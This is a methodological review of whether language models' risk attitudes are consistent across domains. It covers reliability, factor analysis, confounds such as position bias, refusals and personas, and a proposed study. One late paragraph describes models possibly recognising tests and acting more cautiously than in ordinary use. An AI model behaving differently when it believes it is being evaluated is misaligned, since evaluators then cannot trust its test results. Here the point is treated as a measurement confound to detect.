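Reliability is the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects real differences in what the test is meant to measure. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A study then needs 85 independent models, instead of 29, to detect the correlation.

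Repeating a question removes random error, but not a model's particular reaction to the wording. Suppose that when each model answers once, 60% of the variation between models reflects risk attitude, 30% reflects reactions to the wording and 10% is random. The table shows what happens if these shares are the same in both domains.

| Answers per model | Reliability | A true correlation of 0.5 appears as |
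| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100, all to one wording | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100, spread over five wordings | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The 100 answers to one wording would also look much more reliable than they are. If the researchers split them into two halves, the two sets of scores would correlate above 0.99, because both halves contain the same reactions to the wording.

Contreras found a similar pattern in real data. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questions 30 times, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. But when Contreras compared direct questions with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Measures of risk can also depend on wording, as Buchanan and Foster's experiment showed when the change of wording made Llama 3.1 8B almost risk-neutral.

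*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that repeating a rating with the same model can add little information. Ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings agreed most, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

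Rewordings can also be too similar. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if researchers write 25 prompts from each template, and responses within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. Rewordings should therefore come from different writers and use different formats.

Researchers can also correct a correlation by dividing it by the square root in the formula above, but this doesn't add any information. In Contreras's study, the models' descriptions of their own wordiness correlated at 0.40 with human ratings, or 0.71 after correction. The original interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing its ends by the same number gives about −0.3 to 1.2, though a correlation can't exceed 1.

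### When the models hardly differ

If all the models are exactly risk-neutral in every domain, each one is perfectly consistent in level, but they all have the same score. The correlation between domains is then undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero.

When the models are all almost risk-neutral, the correlation between tasks can be calculated, but it mostly reflects measurement error. Suppose that in each task the models' true certainty equivalents have a standard deviation of 1 token and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.72. If the standard deviation of the true values is only 0.1 tokens, reliability falls to 0.04 and the same correlation appears as 0.03.

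The newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested come close to this. When they chose for themselves, five of the nine had a certainty equivalent of exactly 9.50 tokens. We calculate a correlation of 0.44 between these values and the ones for choices on a person's behalf across all nine models, but −0.26 without Claude Opus 5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Whether models that are more cautious for themselves also seem more cautious for others therefore depends on these two models.

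Researchers should therefore report how much risk aversion varies between models alongside any correlation. If it varies little, the average difference between a model's risk aversion in two domains is more informative than the correlation. Researchers can also choose gambles that separate the models better. Gambles involving sums of $10 million, for example, produced risk premiums from around zero to 24%. But researchers shouldn't include only the most cautious and boldest models, because leaving out those in between exaggerates the correlation.

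### Tasks are a sample too

Two tasks give a single correlation, no matter how many models are tested. If the models' rankings differ between a triage task and an investment task, the change in domain or format may be responsible.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need several tasks in each domain. Four tasks in each of three domains give 66 correlations, 18 within a domain and 48 between domains. If the correlations average 0.25 within domains and 0.20 between them, changing the domain hardly matters, and the correlations are low mainly because the tasks measure risk attitudes poorly. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.20, risk attitudes are mostly specific to the domain.

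The number of tasks also determines how well an average score represents tasks that nobody has tried. If k tasks have an average correlation of r, the reliability of their average is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the 50-model study by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, the average correlation between four money tasks was 0.14, so a model's average score across the four has a reliability of only 0.39. Reaching 0.8 would take about 25 such tasks.

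The closest existing template for a large study is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, in which Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents on 12 kinds of task, such as research and software engineering. They first removed the average effects of the task and of the software that connects each model to its tools. They then kept the features of behaviour that were stable within a task, differed between models and had an average correlation of at least 0.3 across tasks. Only 79 of 318 features met all three criteria.

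That result is a reason not to assume that any given behaviour is consistent. The 79 features can't show that models are consistent in general, because the researchers selected them partly for consistency. The test across tasks is also lenient, since it compares any two tasks with at least four models in common. With four models, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 runs from −0.93 to 0.98, although averaging over many pairs of tasks reduces this uncertainty.

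A stricter test is to predict behaviour in a domain left out of the analysis. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this for beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and social science experiments. From some of a model's answers they inferred how likely it considered an event, such as a patient having the disease, and used this to predict its decisions. They fitted the rule linking beliefs to decisions in two domains and tested it in the third, where it explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the most capable models' answers.

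Researchers could estimate a model's caution from investment and navigation tasks, then use that estimate to predict its triage decisions. To be evidence of a consistent risk attitude, the predictions would have to be more accurate than ones that assume the model is as cautious as the average model. Nearly every model sends a dying patient to the front of the queue, so a prediction can be correct even if the estimate of that model's caution is wrong.

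### What factor analysis can add

With many tasks, researchers can use factor analysis to test whether a few underlying dimensions explain the correlations. In the simplest version,

score on task j = loading of task j × general factor + part specific to task j

where a high loading means that the task depends strongly on the general factor. Research on ability often finds one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% for creativity in six domains across 83 models. The creativity factor survived the removal of a domain, repeated analyses with random sets of 60 models and a control for reasoning ability.

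Such percentages can be high even when tasks have little in common. The four money tasks just mentioned are almost unrelated, yet their first component, which is similar to a factor, accounts for about 37% of the variation. Four completely uncorrelated tasks would give 25%, and chance correlations would raise that figure. With six models and twelve tasks, five components always account for all the variation, so the first must account for at least 20% even if the scores are random numbers. Parallel analysis corrects for this by comparing the results with random data of the same size. For *AGC-Bench*, the first factor had a size of 4.89, while random data would usually produce a factor no larger than 1.53.

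Parallel analysis is less helpful when there are many questions and few models. It suggested 19 factors for Contreras's 25 models and 240 direct questions. Contreras judged most of them to be artifacts of the method and kept five, partly because they were easier to interpret. The five factors were nearly the same in both halves of the data, but they explained the answers poorly on standard tests. Both halves also contained the same 25 models, so their agreement doesn't show that new models would produce the same factors.

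A strong factor may also measure something other than what its name suggests. Plisiecki and colleagues found that one component accounted for 47% of the differences between models across the 45 questionnaires. It seemed to reflect how readily models claim to have inner experiences and how much they give socially desirable answers, rather than any trait the questionnaires were designed to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in benchmark scores was largely a proxy for model size. A general factor in risk tasks could similarly reflect capability rather than risk attitude.

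Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, addressed the shortage of models by altering three of them in many ways. They used prompts or training to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time, including a liking for risk, and measured the others. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variation. The 240 runs show which traits change together when someone alters a model, but because they come from only three models, they can't show which traits go together among models in general.

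*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that factor analysis and prediction led to different conclusions for economic benchmarks, so a study of risk attitudes should use both.

### A proposed study

The following design could detect a true correlation of about 0.5 between domains.

| Part of the study | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Model families | 20 |
| Models per family | 3 (60 in total) |
| Domains | 4 (investment, medicine, navigation, operating software) |
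| Tasks per domain | 4 (16 in total) |
| Wordings per task | 5 |
| Levels of risk per wording | 8 |
| Answers per level | 10, half in each order of the options |

If the within-family correlation is 0.6 on both measures, the variance factor is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.36 = 1.72, and the 60 models provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. With a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.45, which can be detected with nearly 80% power in a sample of 35 independent models. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require about 50 families of three even with perfect measurement. There may not be that many families, since Contreras's 25 models came from only 17 developers.

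Each domain would contain the same four types of task: two choices with stated odds, one realistic decision in which the model must judge the odds, and one task that requires a series of actions. Researchers could then compare tasks that share a domain, a format, both or neither. Different people should word the tasks in different domains, so that a model's reaction to one writer's style doesn't carry over from one domain to another. A pilot with other models would help find levels of risk at which models differ.

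Each model would give 400 answers per task and 6,400 across all tasks, for a total of 384,000 across all models. This is more than the 258,000 Contreras collected, and the tasks with a series of actions would cost much more per answer. If money is short, cutting the ten answers per level to four would be better than dropping families or wordings.

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their predictions, for example:

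- The average correlation between tasks that differ in both domain and format is at least 0.3, with an interval that excludes zero when they resample whole families.
- A model's scores in any three domains predict its scores in the fourth better than the average of all models does, and better than its capability does.
- Both results hold whichever family they leave out.

Researchers should also set fixed rules for excluding models, such as a refusal rate above 5% or unstable answers within a task. Sun and colleagues left out Grok 4 because of its rank, which should never be a reason for exclusion.

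A result near zero would be harder to interpret. With 35 effective models, the confidence interval around a single correlation of zero runs from −0.33 to 0.33, so models could still be as consistent as people are in many domains. The researchers could narrow the interval by keeping the tasks secret and adding new model families as developers release them. New models would also test the published predictions more fairly, since nobody could have chosen the tasks to suit them.

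## Other causes of apparent consistency

A study of hundreds of models could still find that those that are cautious in one task tend to be cautious in others, even if no model has a risk attitude that carries across tasks. Anything that differs between models and shifts their results on several tasks in the same direction can produce this pattern. Examples include rating-scale habits, common ancestry, capability, question format, refusals, familiarity with the tests and the character a model plays.

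### General capability

More capable models are better at calculating a gamble's expected value and acting on it. If weaker models tend to be cautious, ranking models by capability will roughly rank them by boldness on any task with stated odds. The OpenAI models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested fit this pattern, but Claude Opus 5 is one of the most capable models in their study and one of the most cautious.

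A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would be correlated among models of equal capability:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tasks, and r₁c and r₂c are each task's correlation with capability. Suppose caution in investment and caution in triage correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.22. After controlling for capability, caution in one task accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the other, compared with 36% before. With 25 independent models, the 95% interval around 0.22 runs from −0.21 to 0.57, so it's unclear whether any correlation remains.

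The calculation removes too little of capability's effect if the measure of capability is noisy. If the benchmark in this example has a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation between capability and each task is about 0.78, and the partial correlation falls to −0.03. Averaging several benchmarks would reduce this problem.

Controlling for capability can also remove consistency that is real. Suppose training in mathematics raises a model's benchmark scores and also leads it to follow expected value in every domain. That tendency helps to predict what the model will do, but the control removes it from the correlation. Researchers should therefore report the correlation both with and without the control.

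### Option order and question format

Suppose a risk-neutral model chooses between a gamble worth 10 tokens and various sure amounts. In 30% of its answers it picks the first option whatever the amounts, and its other answers follow the S-shaped curve from the price list with b = 1. The model's certainty equivalent will appear to be about 9.1 tokens if the sure amount always comes first, and about 10.9 if the gamble does.

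If the sure option comes first in every task, models with a stronger tendency to pick the first option will look more cautious in all of them. A group of risk-neutral models, ranked by apparent caution, could then fall in the same order in investment, medicine and navigation tasks.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in five languages. Position bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. Many experiments on risk have used models below that size, including all four models that Kocielnik and colleagues steered.

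Models also favour different positions in a list of options. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. If the safe option always came first, these preferences would make the ChatGPT models look more cautious than Claude 3 Haiku.

An option's label can affect a model's choice, as can its position. In *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, Chen, Domingo and Hayes randomly assigned the labels F and J to the options. GPT-3.5 favoured J under all three wordings of the prompt, while GPT-4o showed little preference for either letter. Researchers should therefore vary labels and positions separately.

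*GYROval* (2026) argues that shuffling the options is the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns only text. Telling the model the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does having it reason first. In the example above, using both orders equally often brings the certainty equivalent back to 10 tokens. A model that always picks the first option would then take the sure amount half the time, whatever its size. Researchers shouldn't call such a model risk-neutral, because its answers contain no information about its risk attitude.

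Shuffling doesn't help when the type of question changes the answer. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at the cost of a yearly tax. In the first round of these voting questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times, even when a household with an income of $75,000 would have to pay $3,000 a year for five years. The researchers had earlier asked for the maximum tax instead, and Haiku's median answers ranged from only $575 to $1,650 for a household with a higher income of $100,000.

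Letting the models reason before they answered the open question also multiplied Haiku's figures by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. A format can therefore change a model's answers by more than many of the differences between models that researchers want to explain. These results concern willingness to pay, however, and the size of the effect on risk attitudes could be different.

Haiku may have a habit of saying yes. The prompt always listed No before Yes, and Alexander and Kling say they still plan to swap the order. If the question in a risk experiment were always whether to accept the gamble, a model with this habit would look bold in every domain. Researchers could detect the habit by asking half the time whether to accept the sure option instead.

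Another control is to change something that should affect the answer. Alexander and Kling checked whether yes votes fell as the tax rose, and Haiku and GPT-4o mini failed this test at an income of $75,000. For gambles, researchers could raise the probability of the better outcome, which should make the gamble more attractive whatever a model's attitude to risk. If a model's choices never change, it isn't weighing the outcomes. Passing the test is weaker evidence that it is weighing them, because a model can also respond correctly by following a rule of thumb.

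### Refusals and careful-sounding answers

If researchers count refusals as caution, a model that refuses often in every domain will look consistently cautious, even if it takes more risks than other models when it answers. For example, a model that refuses 30% of the questions and chooses the sure option in 40% of its answers would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, higher than a model that answers everything and chooses the sure option half the time. Mikaelson and colleagues make a version of this mistake when they treat Claude Opus 5.5's refusals as extreme risk aversion.

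Leaving out refusals can also distort a comparison, because models differ in how often they give a usable answer. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports 138 unwanted answers from Llama 3.1 8B in 450 requests but none from GPT-5. Researchers can calculate each score twice, first counting every missing answer as a gamble and then as a sure choice. Llama's score would then range from 28% to 58%. If two models' ranges overlap, the data don't show which is more cautious.

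Counting cautious phrases isn't a reliable substitute for asking people how guarded a model seems. Contreras counted markers of refusal in the answers of 25 models and compared the counts with people's ratings of how guarded the models were. The correlation was −0.42, so models that used more of these markers tended to be rated less guarded. Contreras didn't use the counts any further.

Safety training may teach models to prefer answers that sound careful. If most scenarios describe the sure option with words such as "guaranteed" or "closely monitored", a model with this preference will choose it in every domain. *AI as Decision-Maker* found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased caution, but a preference for careful wording could explain part of that increase. If the training instead made models averse to uncertainty in general, they would have a real risk attitude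 that is shared across domains, and the training would be its cause.

Contreras's results show that models can describe themselves as more or less careful than they are. People saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Contreras suggests that training leads models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. This explanation doesn't fit every model. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, yet people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

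Researchers can test for a preference for cautious wording by describing the risky option cautiously and the certain option boldly. For example, a "careful, closely supervised programme" could have an even chance of curing 20 patients or none, while a "bold new treatment" reliably cures 8. A model that dislikes uncertainty would choose the bold treatment, while a model that prefers cautious wording would choose the programme.

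### Familiar questions and recognised tests

Some risk tests are so well known that a model may have learned the standard answers. Mazyaki and colleagues used one such test, a list of ten choices that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. In the first choice, the safer option offers a 10% chance of $2.00 and a 90% chance of $1.60, and the riskier one offers a 10% chance of $3.85 and a 90% chance of $0.10. The chance of the higher amount in each option then rises by ten percentage points with each choice. A risk-neutral chooser switches to the riskier option at the fifth choice, where its average payoff is about $1.98 and the safer option's is $1.80.

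Many of the models followed this pattern and explained that expected value favours switching there. A model that had memorised the switch point would give the same answers as one that calculated it. If it had also memorised the standard answers to other famous problems, it would look consistently risk-neutral, but those answers wouldn't predict what it does in an unfamiliar situation. Changing $3.85 to $2.50 would distinguish memorisation from calculation, because a risk-neutral chooser would then switch at the eighth choice.

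There is direct evidence that models can identify what questionnaire items measure. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, morality and dark personality traits, though none about risk. The models matched questions to the right trait with an average score of 0.94 out of 1, where guessing among five traits would give 0.2. When asked for a particular score on a question, GPT-5 missed it by 0.10 points on average, compared with 1.73 for choosing at random on a five-point scale.

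These abilities don't prove that the models memorised the questionnaires. A model can tell that a question about being reserved concerns extraversion without having seen it before. When Han and colleagues asked models to reproduce specific questions, the average similarity between their answers and the real text was 0.31, about the same as for a plain definition of the trait (0.32). GPT-5 did better, at 0.56, and filled in a missing keyword correctly 79% of the time.

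Recognising what a questionnaire measures can distort the results of a study of risk attitudes as much as memorising the questions. A model that does so can answer every question as a careful person would, producing high correlations between financial, medical and social risks. New questions would rule out memorised answers, but the model could still recognise what they measure. To rule that out, researchers need tasks in which the risk is part of some other job, such as choosing between two ways of repairing a program.

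A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. If some models become more careful during tests and others don't, the first group will look more cautious in experiments in every domain, but may not be more cautious in ordinary use. Han and colleagues' results are about models recognising questionnaires, and don't show that models change their risk-taking when they notice a test. Alexander and Kling say they didn't test whether models behave differently when they believe the stakes are real.

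To test whether a model's caution depends on recognizing a test, researchers can give it the same decision in an obvious experiment and in a realistic work session, then ask a fresh copy of the model how likely each prompt is to be a test. If caution rises with the copy's estimate, recognition may be contributing to the results. Researchers would still need to vary the signs of a test separately from the task's difficulty and stakes.

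### Reasoning settings and system prompts

Differences between models can come from their settings. Mazyaki and colleagues, for example, list GPT-5 with minimal reasoning alongside a DeepSeek model built for extended reasoning. If longer reasoning makes a model more likely to follow expected value, their difference will persist across tasks even if both models would make similar choices with the same amount of reasoning.

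Researchers can't always compare models at the same reasoning setting. Mikaelson and colleagues used each company's default for the frontier models because users can't turn reasoning off in several of them. Researchers can still run each model at two or more of its available settings. If one model's results vary as much between settings as results vary between models, the ranking is weak evidence about the models themselves.

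The system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's question, can also make a model's risk attitudes appear consistent. An instruction to protect customers' savings may make the model cautious in every financial task, and a general instruction to avoid harm could make it cautious in medical tasks as well. Researchers should use the same system prompt for every model and repeat some tasks with a different prompt.

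*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had two OpenAI models simulate people choosing between lotteries and found that switching the prompt between English and Chinese significantly changed their risk attitudes.

A company may change the model during a study. Alexander and Kling could access their two newest models only under names without version dates, so tests run a week apart may have used different versions. Running all the tasks in mixed order on the same day would prevent an update from being mistaken for a difference between domains.

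### Instructed characters

Telling a model to play a character can change its risk attitude substantially. In the simulated gambling study *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's average risk score was 17.5 when it played a rich person, 40.2 as a middle-income person and 63.4 as a poor person. The model's weights were the same each time, so the character must account for the difference.

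Assigning a model a character can also affect its risk attitude in a task that the character's description never mentions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) told agents what their attitude to risk was and what they intended to do when a choice was risky. The agents then searched for food among predators and had to learn the dangers from experience. Their risk-attitude parameter was 0.33 for the cautious character, 0.70 for the neutral one and 1.40 for the risk-seeking one, compared with 0.74 for people. The researchers chose these three descriptions from eight because their effects were clearly different, so other descriptions may have less effect.

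Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors from character descriptions, but these didn't change how models played. The descriptions in the foraging study may have worked because they included how the agent intended to handle risk, which makes them more like instructions.

Giving a model a character doesn't affect every measure equally. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave descriptions of 400 people, half men and half women, to Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The table shows Llama's average results.

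| Measure | Male characters | Female characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled risk-loving | 44% | 4% |
| Amount of $10 put into a stock fund | $6.33 | $5.11 |
| Parameter for risky gains, from gambles | 1.218 | 1.219 |

The character's sex made a large difference to the label and a moderate difference to the investment, but practically none to the gambles. Age followed a similar pattern. A researcher who left out the gambles would therefore conclude that the characters had consistent risk attitudes. However, the format of the gambles may have hidden small differences, because it offered only seven sure amounts and required the models to switch exactly once.

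Models also differ in how well they follow such instructions. Mazyaki and colleagues told ten models to act as a highly cautious person or as an adventurer who loves risk. Most changed their choices considerably, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly did, and DeepSeek's chat model took more risks when told to be cautious. If every model in a study is told to play the same character, the ranking may partly reflect how well each one follows instructions.

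*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) distinguishes measuring a risk attitude from assigning one. In a simulated race to develop AI, replacing the most cautious character with the boldest raised models' rate of unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. Among 341 people, scores on a separate risk task had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). The paper concludes that an assigned character is a strong instruction and isn't evidence that the model has a stable preference of its own.

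The same question arises when researchers don't assign a character, because developers train chatbots to present themselves as a helpful assistant. A risk attitude measured under these conditions may describe only the assistant character. It can still help predict the model's behavior as long as the model keeps playing that character. But if a hospital's system prompt tells the model to act as an experienced emergency nurse, earlier tests of the assistant may no longer apply.

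Researchers can separate the model's effect from the character's by testing every model with several characters in every domain. If model A is more cautious than model B whether they play an assistant, a nurse or a fund manager, the difference probably comes from the models. If which model is more cautious depends on the character, researchers should attribute the risk attitude to the combination of model and character.

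### Measuring a second trait

In many of these problems, scores agree because researchers collected them in the same way. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design to make this visible. It measures at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and compares all the correlations.

Suppose researchers measure risk attitude and generosity in a group of models, using a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5 and a series of choices between two options. The table shows invented correlations, with each measure's reliability on the diagonal.

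| | Risk, questionnaire | Generosity, questionnaire | Risk, choices | Generosity, choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk, questionnaire | 0.90 | | | |
| Generosity, questionnaire | 0.55 | 0.88 | | |
| Risk, choices | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.92 | |
| Generosity, choices | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

All the measures are reliable, but the questionnaire and choice measures of risk attitude correlate at only 0.20. Risk attitude and generosity correlate much more strongly when measured by the same method, at 0.55 for the questionnaire and 0.60 for the choices. The most likely explanation is that some models give higher ratings to everything or favour options in a certain position. A researcher who used only the questionnaire to ask about financial and medical risks would probably find a high correlation and mistake this response habit for a risk attitude shared across both domains.

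*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates the criteria for ergonomics research. The reliabilities must be the highest numbers in the table. Measures of the same trait by different methods must also correlate well, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method. If the two measures of risk attitude correlated at 0.70 and the correlations between different traits were all below 0.30, the table would support a risk attitude that doesn't depend on the method.

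A test of consistency across domains should change the domain and the method together. If risk attitudes are consistent, caution in investment gambles should correlate more strongly with caution in realistic medical cases than with generosity in choices that use the same format as the gambles. Changing the method can include changing the language, as *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes for tests of models' abilities.

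*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the criteria to models playing users with assigned personalities. It measured six personality traits with three methods and made 360 comparisons. The correlation between two measures of the same trait was significantly above zero in 99% of them. It was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79%, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. Only 68% of the comparisons met all three criteria, even though the average correlation between measures of the same trait was 0.73.

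The design requires many models because it compares uncertain correlations. With 30 models, chance could easily explain a difference between 0.65 and 0.55. Researchers would also need to control for capability, which the design doesn't rule out as an explanation. If more capable models follow expected value under both methods but aren't more generous, the two measures of risk attitude will agree and the table will meet the criteria.

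### Causes that hide consistency

Habits and capability can also make models look less consistent than they are. For example, a risk-neutral model that often picks the first option will look cautious in an investment task that lists the sure amount first and bold in a medical task that lists the gamble first.

Capability can make models less cautious in one task and more cautious in another. More capable models may gamble more readily when the odds are stated, because they follow expected value, but choose more urgent triage categories, because they notice more warning signs. Suppose capability correlates at −0.5 with caution in gambles and at 0.5 with caution in triage, and the two kinds of caution correlate at only 0.1. Controlling for capability raises that last correlation to (0.1 + 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.47. Contreras found a similar increase in a different setting, where the correlation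 between models' descriptions of their own responsiveness and other models' ratings of it rose from 0.53 to 0.67 after controlling for the length and style of the answers.

The norms of a domain can also hide a shared risk attitude. A doctor who likes to gamble still follows the protocol for chest pain. If every model follows that protocol, their triage decisions will hardly differ. If some models follow American guidelines and others European ones, the guidelines may determine how the models rank, rather than their risk attitudes. Risk attitudes would have more influence on the decisions if the prompt stated one guideline and offered only choices that it permits.

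Users may want a model to adapt to each domain's norms. But as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, the more a model adapts to context, the less a controlled test can predict what it will do elsewhere.

Differences in stakes cause a similar problem, because several models become more cautious as the sums grow. A decision about a patient's life differs from a small investment in both stakes and domain, so a model with a single risk attitude could seem to have two. Researchers can't exactly match a sum of money to an illness, but they can include small and large stakes in both domains. This could show that models that are cautious with large investments are also cautious with serious illnesses, a pattern that comparing small investments with serious illnesses could miss.

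## What a correlation across domains would show

Suppose a sound study of 60 models found a correlation of 0.5 between caution in investment and caution in medicine. People could draw four increasingly ambitious conclusions from it, but each needs more evidence than the correlation alone.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction: a new model's investment score helps to predict its medical score | Accurate predictions for similar models that weren't in the study |
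| Common trait: both scores reflect one tendency that varies between models | Results from several domains and formats that fit a single factor, after ruling out capability and answering habits |
| Single cause: one thing inside each model produces both kinds of caution | Changes inside individual models that shift choices in both domains |
| Deployment: the trait governs what a model does at work | Scores that predict decisions in real work, and changes to the trait that alter those decisions |

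Sun and colleagues describe models' risk attitudes as intrinsic because five models kept the same order across three tasks. That description implies a common trait, and perhaps a single cause, but the evidence mainly supports using a model's rank on one task to predict its rank on another.

### What prediction is worth

A correlation of 0.5 explains 0.5² = 25% of the variance in medical caution. The typical error of a prediction shrinks by much less, because variance is measured in squared units:

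error with the test = error without it × √(1 − r²)

At r = 0.5 the error is multiplied by √0.75, or about 0.87, so it shrinks by only 13%.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Reduction in typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% |

Suppose models' caution scores in medicine and investment have a correlation of 0.5, and the medical scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Before any testing, the best guess for a new model's medical score is 50, with a 95% range of about 30 to 70. If the model scores one standard deviation above average on investment caution, the best guess rises to 55 and the range narrows to about 38 to 72. A hospital that requires a medical score of at least 45 would still face a 12% chance that the model falls short.

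The same correlation is more useful for choosing among many models. If the hospital picks the most cautious of ten models in investment, that model's medical score will be about 58 on average, compared with 50 for a model picked at random and 65 for one picked by a perfect medical test. The investment test therefore provides half the benefit of a perfect medical test, although about one time in five the chosen model will be less cautious with patients than the average model.

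These predictions hold only for models like the ones in the study. If the next generation follows expected value in every domain, the differences between models that produced the correlation will disappear, and the investment test will no longer help anyone choose a model.

### A perfect correlation between opposite attitudes

A correlation of 1 doesn't show that models are cautious in both domains. The table gives four invented models' certainty equivalents for gambles that each have an expected value of 10.

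| Invented model | Investment | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 11 |
| B | 7 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 13 |
| D | 9 | 14 |

Each model's medical value is exactly 5 higher than its investment value, so the correlation is 1. Yet every model is risk-averse with money and risk-seeking with patients. If a hospital chose model A for its caution with money, it would get the least risk-seeking of the four, but model A would still prefer the medical gamble to a sure 10.

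This can happen because a correlation compares each score with its own domain's average and ignores how high or low that average is. Someone who knew both averages could still predict the medical scores perfectly, so the claim about prediction holds. To show whether the models are cautious, researchers also have to report each domain's average on a scale that marks risk neutrality.

### Differences between models and causes within one

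The relationship between typing speed and mistakes across people is the reverse of the relationship within each person. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

A latent variable is a quantity, such as extraversion, that researchers can't observe and have to infer from several scores. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argue that data on how people differ can support the claim that a latent variable explains those differences. Such data can't show that the same variable operates within each person, because that requires evidence about individuals.

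A correlation across language models does not show that making a model more cautious in one domain will make it more cautious in another. Suppose models A, B and C have caution scores of 50, 60 and 70 in both investment and medicine. A new system prompt raises every model's investment score by 5 and lowers its medical score by 5. The correlation across models is 1 with or without the new prompt, so a bank that relied on it would wrongly expect a prompt that made its model more cautious about investment to make it more cautious about medicine too.

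The causes can also differ from model to model. One model may be cautious in both domains because its training rewarded careful-sounding answers, and another because it overestimates danger. The two could share the same point on the chart but respond differently if their beliefs about the odds were corrected.

Evidence about individuals is easier to collect for models than for people. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that studies of whether people's self-descriptions and risky behaviour share one disposition have to rely on correlations across people, whereas researchers can change a model's internal state and observe the effect on both its self-descriptions and its behaviour.

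### A trait that causes the scores or an index that summarises them

Researchers can average a model's caution scores in investment, medicine and navigation even if the three are unrelated. The average may be only an index, like socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and occupation. When someone loses a job, the drop in income lowers their status, not the other way round. A trait would cause all three scores, as flu causes both a fever and a cough, so changing the trait should change all three. If caution is only an index, training a model to be more careful with patients will raise the average without affecting how the model handles money.

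A single common factor leaves a recognisable pattern in the correlations. If it accounts for everything the tasks share, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each task depends on the factor. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for investment, 0.7 for medicine, 0.6 for navigation and 0.5 for operating software. Investment and medicine then correlate at 0.56, and navigation and software at 0.30. There are three ways to divide the four domains into two pairs, and multiplying the two correlations gives the same result each time:

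0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

If the real products clearly differ, one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations. This check needs at least four domains, because with only three, the three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

Even a perfect fit doesn't establish a single cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, independent causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose models differ in 100 unrelated habits, such as noticing deadlines or preferring actions they can undo, and each habit counts equally. Investment decisions depend on 50 of these habits, chosen at random, and medical decisions depend on 50 drawn independently from the same 100. About 25 habits affect both, so the two scores correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, even though the models have no general trait of caution.

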